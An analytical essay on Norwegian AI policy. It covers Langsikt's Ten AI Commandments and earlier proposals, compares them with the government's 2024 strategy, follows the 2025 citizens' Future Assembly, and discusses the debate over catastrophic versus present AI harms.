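Torgeir Micaelsen became digitalisation minister in 2026. According to Haraldsen (2026), in *Norge trenger en ny KI-strategi*, he has to balance dependence on foreign technology companies against a wish for more national freedom of action. A hypothetical purchase shows how far the commandments help with that. Suppose a ministry wants a model to draft replies to people who write about their benefits. The ministry handles a million letters a year, and a caseworker checks every draft. In trials, the best American model gets 97 percent of drafts right and a Norwegian one gets 93 percent.

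The public services commandment supports choosing the American model, since caseworkers would have to catch 40,000 more faulty drafts with the Norwegian one. The digital infrastructure commandment supports choosing the Norwegian model, since public agencies should ensure access to secure and reliable models and a foreign supplier brings the vulnerability that Mofoss warned about. The American company could raise its price, retire the model or lose its permission to export it. The letters also contain details about illness, debt and divorce.

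A model can be partly foreign and partly Norwegian. In August 2026 Norway's National Library launched Borealis 2.0, a family of models for the two written forms of Norwegian. Nygård-Hansen (2026), in *Norge betalte for teksten, men grunnmodellen er Googles*, explains that the library starts with Google's open Gemma models and trains them further on Norwegian text. The state pays 45 million kroner a year for the right to use newspaper articles. The smaller models run on local equipment, and Nygård-Hansen got one working on a laptop, so users don't have to send sensitive letters to an outside server.

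Borealis removes part of the dependence, because Google can't switch off a copy that runs on a Norwegian machine. But the library still needs Google or someone else to release the next good base model. Chinese companies such as Z.ai also release open models, and Løland (2026), in *Imponerende og noen ganger skummelt gode*, asks whether a small country like Norway can trust them. Running such a model locally keeps the letters in Norway, but the developer could still have trained in a bias or a hidden weakness.

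The commandments don't rank the two goals. The closest they come is a clause under which the state should protect models according to their importance for society and national security. A system that pays benefits is critical, so it would need more protection than one that answers letters about them, where a delay is only a nuisance. On that reading, the ministry could buy the American model for routine letters, keep the most sensitive ones on a local model, and make sure the local model can take over everything if the supplier disappears. This seems the sensible answer, but it means paying for two systems. Staff would also have to use the reserve regularly, because a model that sits idle for three years will be out of date when the ministry needs it.

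### Less about accidents than in 2023

The published summary of the commandments gives less attention to AI safety than Langsikt's 2023 submission did. The submission was largely about models that nobody understands well, and in it Langsikt asked for safety research, a register of accidents and stricter liability. The summary is mostly about sovereignty, infrastructure and who gets the gains. It mentions safe frameworks and secure models, but not catastrophic accidents or the possibility that people lose control of an AI system. These risks were already being discussed in Norway at the time, as Teknologirådet and NIM had published their report on superintelligence in December 2025.

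The summary does not show that Langsikt has stopped worrying about such risks. It gives each commandment two or three sentences, and the 44 recommendations could easily include safety measures. Langsikt also wrote the submission in its own name, whereas 15 outside experts had to agree on the commandments, and a group of that size tends to settle on what all its members can sign. The phrase "transformative AI" also suggests that the group expects very powerful systems. Open Philanthropy, which later funded Langsikt's aid work, helped popularise the term for AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did.

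The omission still matters, because many politicians will read the ten principles but not the recommendations. A minister who read only the principles would find good reasons to build data centres, train Norwegian models and share the profits, but little on what to do if one of those models behaved in a way its developers had not intended and could not explain.

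## What has Norwegian politics taken up, on AI and on future generations?

An official document citing Langsikt, or a politician crediting it, would be evidence that it influenced a policy. So would the state adopting a proposal some time after Langsikt made it, if hardly anyone else had proposed the same thing. A government appointment of one of Langsikt's staff to a public committee would at least show access. Agreement between the government and Langsikt proves little on its own, because many people want Norway to spend more on AI research.

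There is no known citation or credit for Langsikt's AI proposals, or committee seat linked to them, though a parliamentary paper or party programme may mention them. The remaining way to judge their influence is to compare what Langsikt asked for with what the government did.

### Langsikt's AI proposals and government policy

The government published its digitalisation strategy in September 2024, ten months after Langsikt's submission. Its AI section ends with 16 measures. Langsikt did not make some of the requests below until 2026, in the Ten AI Commandments.

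| Langsikt's request | Government policy | Status | Link to Langsikt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend the "AI billion" on safety and interpretability (2023) | Six AI research centres, one of them on trustworthy AI | Partly adopted | None known |
| Prioritise AI infrastructure (2026) | A 2024 promise to study the need for computing power, then the supercomputer Olivia | Partly adopted | None, since the policy came first |
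| Give everyone in Norway models trained on Norwegian data (2026) | A 2024 promise of such models, then the Borealis family | Largely adopted | None, since the promise came first |
| Don't rely on the EU AI Act alone (2023) | A draft law that brings the Act into Norwegian law | Partly adopted | None known |
| Hold an official inquiry into AI and security (2023) | Not among the 16 measures | Not adopted in 2024, unknown since | None |
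| Appoint a global AI ambassador (2023) | A general promise to take an active role abroad | Not adopted in 2024, unknown since | None |

The Norwegian Government had already promised computing power and language models when Langsikt's expert group asked for them, so the group's request can't have prompted those promises. Just before the strategy calls for national computing power and models adapted to Norwegian and Sámi, it refers to a report by Teknologirådet, which shows that the ministry had read that advice. Langsikt would need a similar citation to show that it influenced the strategy, but the AI section doesn't mention it.

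It is less clear whether Langsikt influenced the research money. The government promised the billion kroner before Langsikt wrote its submission, and the money comes on top of about 850 million kroner that the Research Council allocates to AI and robotics. The strategy called for research centres for "the development and use of AI in society", which is much broader than safety. One of the six centres, TRUST, works on trustworthy AI, which is fairly close to what Langsikt had in mind. But Norway's 2020 AI strategy had already set out seven principles for trustworthy AI, including that AI systems must be safe and technically robust, and Langsikt was not founded until 2023.

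Norway would have adopted the EU AI Act whatever Langsikt said, because the Act applies to the European Economic Area, to which Norway belongs. The English version of the strategy calls the Act "first and foremost a product liability act". This is misleading, because the Act sets safety requirements and gives an injured person no claim for compensation. The government's promise to adopt the Act therefore did not meet Langsikt's request for strict liability.

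None of the 16 measures mentions strict liability, a national accident register or a body to investigate AI accidents. These were among Langsikt's more distinctive proposals, so adopting them would have been better evidence of its influence than another supercomputer. The strategy comes close to Langsikt's position on health data, promising easier access and a review of the Health Research Act, which has hardly changed since 2009. But hospitals, researchers and companies all had their own reasons to ask for these changes.

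The list doesn't include an AI safety institute either, which would test powerful models for dangerous abilities on the government's behalf. Britain and the United States announced theirs in November 2023, the month of Langsikt's submission, and Norway was not a founding member of the international network of institutes formed a year later. A Norwegian institute could check how models behave in Norwegian and in Norwegian power grids or hospitals, which foreign testers have little reason to do. But it would struggle to hire people who can test the strongest models, and developers might not give a small country early access. Joining the work of a larger institute seems a better use of the money. If Norway did set up its own institute, that would be weak evidence of Langsikt's influence, because ministers could have copied the British one.

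### Other Norwegians with the same ideas

Six Conservative members of parliament put forward 20 AI proposals at almost the same time as Langsikt. The minister's reply, the Norwegian Government's *Representantforslag om Norges neste steg for kunstig intelligens*, answers a committee letter of 5 December 2023, and Langsikt's submission is dated five days before that letter. The first proposal was that the government should find out which laws become unclear when applied to AI. A Conservative Party report with nearly the same title, *Neste steg for kunstig intelligens*, covers European regulation, supervision, research, infrastructure and international cooperation.

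The politicians can hardly have drawn up 20 proposals from a document that was less than a week old. Langsikt had existed since April and may have spoken to some of them, but nothing in the reply or the party report suggests that it did. In January 2024 the union Tekna (2024) backed all 20 proposals and agreed with the need for regulation, supervision, skills and infrastructure. An official drafting the strategy that winter had similar advice from the largest opposition party, a big union and Langsikt, which was nine months old. If the official followed that advice, Langsikt is the least likely of the three to have decided the matter.

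Few Norwegian institutions used to discuss superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses the most intelligent humans. In December 2025, Teknologirådet and NIM published a report on it, the fourth year in a row that they had written a joint report on technology and human rights. The report opens with a line from Karel Čapek's 1936 novel about intelligent newts, roughly that one side must give way and everyone knows which. According to the foreword, they chose the subject because the leading technology companies say they want to build superintelligence, and success could have large consequences for people and sharpen geopolitical tensions.

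Public bodies in Norway now take seriously a possibility that Langsikt raised in 2023. They could easily have got the idea from the companies themselves, and they approached it through human rights, which are NIM's mandate but were never Langsikt's main focus.

### How the Future Assembly worked

Langsikt's part in the 2025 Future Assembly, a citizens' assembly, is far better documented. In a citizens' assembly, randomly chosen people get time and expert advice and try to agree on recommendations. Seven organisations commissioned the Future Assembly: Save the Children, Norwegian Church Aid, Caritas, WWF Norway, the Norwegian Children and Youth Council, the environmental organisation The Future in Our Hands, and Langsikt. Eirik Mofoss told Euronews (2025) that the aim was to "spark a national conversation".

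The organisations asked how Norway, one of the world's richest countries, can use its wealth to benefit the world, itself and future generations. They added three narrower questions: which values should guide the choice, which global problems Norway has particular reason to help solve, and how it should use its sovereign wealth fund, usually called the Oil Fund.

Selection for the Future Assembly began on 13 November 2024, when 40,000 randomly chosen adults received an invitation by text message or through Digipost, a digital mailbox. According to the assembly's *The Citizens Assembly for Norways Future* (2025), 3,785 people signed up, along with 31 people aged 16 to 18 who heard about it mainly through schools. The organisers then drew 66 members to match the population by sex, age, region, education and vote in the 2021 election. They gave 19 places to people under 25, who were also meant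 to represent children too young to attend.

This second draw corrected a large educational bias. About three-quarters of those who signed up had higher education, compared with just over a third of those drawn, according to Pope (2025) in *Norway's citizens want to share their fortune with future generations and the world*. The draw could not correct for interest in the subject, though. More than nine in ten people ignored the invitation, and those who answered probably cared more than most. Ten of the 66 later dropped out, mostly because of work or health, which left 56.

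The members met eight times between 14 January and 10 April 2025, six times online and twice for a weekend in person, for a total of 52.5 hours per member. They began with Norway's wealth and its moral obligations, then studied the Oil Fund with help from people including Knut Kjær, the fund's first chief executive. In mid-March they imagined possible futures and wrote their first drafts. On 25 March they presented the drafts at an open meeting and took comments. Four days later they marked each draft as good, needing work or worth cutting, and in April they voted anonymously.

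SoCentral and We Do Democracy, two organisations that specialise in such processes, provided the secretariat that ran the meetings, and a separate expert group helped to find the speakers. The seven commissioners controlled neither group. Cathrine Skar of SoCentral told Pope that many recommendations did not match the organisations' own positions. The commissioners saw the drafts at the open meeting in March, but the members decided what to do with any comments.

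Several foundations and some of the commissioners provided the money. Pope puts the cost at €430,000, while *What to do with 1.7 trillion euros?* (2025), from a German website on citizens' assemblies, gives a budget of 3.8 million kroner, or about €324,000. The funders included the European Climate Foundation and the Sunrise Project, which both work on climate change. Langsikt is not on either list of funders.

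### What the members recommended

Nineteen proposals received the more than 75 percent support needed to become recommendations. Several concern the Oil Fund. Members wanted parliament to earmark the money it takes from the fund each year for purposes such as education, health and research. They also wanted the fund to set aside a share for investments in developing countries, with higher risk and lower returns. Reuters' *How should Norway spend its cash?* (2025) led with the lower returns.

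A call for a "drastic" increase in spending on renewable energy fell short with 70.2 percent of the vote, but passed once the members removed the word "drastic". A proposal to lower the Oil Fund's return requirement for sustainable investments also failed, though the narrower one on developing countries passed. Of the recommendations whose vote share is known, the most popular, with 89 percent, was to hold more citizens' assemblies and make them a permanent part of parliament's work if they prove effective. The members may not have been neutral on this question, since they had just spent 52 hours in an assembly themselves.

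The seventh recommendation, which matters most for Langsikt's wider cause, calls for an independent commissioner for future generations, who would assess political decisions against Norway's long-term interests and make their own proposals. The members took the idea from Wales. Sophie Howe, Wales's first commissioner, welcomed the recommendation in the Oman Observer's *Norway's responsibility to future generations* (2025) and described it as a demand for a legal framework.

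The recommendation is less ambitious than that. In Wales, a 2015 law obliges public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions and sets seven goals for them to work towards, so the commissioner can hold them to these duties and goals. The Norwegian text proposes a commissioner with a clear mandate but no such duties for anyone else. If a ministry wanted to postpone railway maintenance for a fourth year to balance its budget, a commissioner under a Welsh-style law could point to the ministry's legal duty to consider the long-term effects. Without such a law, the commissioner could write a critical report, but the ministry could ignore it.

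AI was a minor topic in the assembly. In their eighteenth recommendation, the members asked for regulation against misuse such as fake news and propaganda, and for Norway to follow the EU AI Act. They also wanted AI to be used to make the bureaucracy more efficient and adapt teaching to each pupil. Elsewhere they warned that AI and manipulated information can undermine trust. They did not mention loss of control or catastrophic accidents. None of the listed speakers was an AI specialist, so these are roughly the views of well-informed citizens who had not been briefed on AI.

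### How politicians responded

The assembly presented its report on 13 May 2025, four months before the general election. Andreas Bjelland Eriksen, the climate and environment minister, told the public broadcaster NRK that the assembly was "exciting" and that Norway needed more of them. His praise was for the method and did not commit the government to any of the 19 recommendations. The government had not responded directly when Pope wrote about the assembly that summer. Pope found one candidate who had taken up the members' cause, Gerd Samuelsen of the Centre Party, who wrote in a local newspaper that candidates could not claim to listen to the people and then ignore them.

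Two members of the assembly's stakeholder advisory board also praised the project. Kristin Halvorsen, a former finance minister, welcomed the new voices, and Knut Kjær thought people in power in Norway would listen. Kjær also told Pope that the media reaction was disappointing and that it was hard to translate the report into party programmes. The timing probably made that harder, because Norwegian parties usually adopt their programmes at congresses in the spring of an election year, and most of that work was over by mid-May.

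A deeper problem was that no politician had asked for the advice. Euronews notes that citizens' assemblies are particularly powerful when they have a link to policymakers. The Welsh government had started the year-long national conversation that led to the Welsh law, so ministers had a reason to act on the answers. In Norway, the seven organisations could make promises only about their own work. They promised to reply within a month, hold public events, present the report in parliament and assess after 12 months what the recommendations had led to.

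Framtiden i våre hender, one of the seven, drafted a statement for its 2025 national meeting, *Lytt til folkepanelene, ta vare på mennesker og miljø* (2025), proposing to work on three of the recommendations: lower consumption, the future generations commissioner and more citizens' assemblies. Lower consumption has long been the organisation's own cause. The statement also mentions a citizens' panel on sustainable consumption that the government itself had appointed, so the minister's enthusiasm for the method may not have come from the Future Assembly.

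More than a year after the report, there was little visible effect of the assembly on policy. *The Norwegian Future Panel* (Ohren, 2026), an entry in an online database of such projects, has a section on influence and effects that lists the themes of the recommendations but no law, office or budget change. Ohren sat on the assembly's board of advisers on deliberative democracy and so had good reason to include any success. But the entry is brief and its section on lessons learned is empty, so it may omit an effect.

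If Norway does appoint a commissioner for future generations, Langsikt can fairly claim to have helped set up the assembly and write a question that put future generations on the agenda from the first day. Claiming credit for the idea of a commissioner would be awkward, because the assembly's authority rests on its members having reached their own conclusions. Dina von Heimburg of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, who spoke to the members in March about a representative for the future, was also a more direct source for the idea than Langsikt.

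### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harm?

Mímir Kristjánsson, a member of parliament for the left-wing party Rødt, thinks people debating AI have their priorities wrong. In *Kappløpet mot apokalypsen*, a September 2026 column in the newspaper Klassekampen, he told readers to forget the doomsday prophecies because AI is already doing harm (Kristjánsson, 2026). The column starts from the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a technician at Anthropic who wrote that the big American AI companies were gambling with people's lives. It does not start from the work of a Norwegian think tank. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that studies automated decisions, made a milder version of the argument in 2025, and they were also writing about the wider debate.

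The worry is reasonable in principle, because ministers and journalists have limited time, and discussing human extinction can take time away from problems such as a welfare system that wrongly accuses people of fraud. But the 2024 strategy suggests that distant risks had not crowded out present ones in Norwegian AI policy by then. Its AI section warns about privacy, discrimination, human rights, disinformation and attacks on infrastructure, but does not mention more distant risks such as superintelligence or loss of control.

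The criticism also fits Langsikt's own writing poorly. The 2023 submission covered discrimination, economic upheaval and democracy, and had only one sentence on human catastrophe. The published summary of the Ten AI Commandments did not mention catastrophic risk.

The critics have a better case on remedies. Langsikt's most developed proposals in 2023 dealt with accidents and misuse, and they work less well for slow, undramatic harm. For example, a municipality might use software that selects benefit claims for extra checks and picks immigrants slightly more often than others with the same income and family situation. There would be no accident to investigate. Each affected family would wait three more weeks for its money, and few would sue over that even under strict liability. Langsikt also treated democracy only briefly, mostly through the detection and labelling of fake media.

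One of the 2023 proposals, the register of AI systems in sensitive areas, would serve both sides. If it covered welfare and were open to the public, a journalist could find out which municipalities had bought the software and ask them for the figures.
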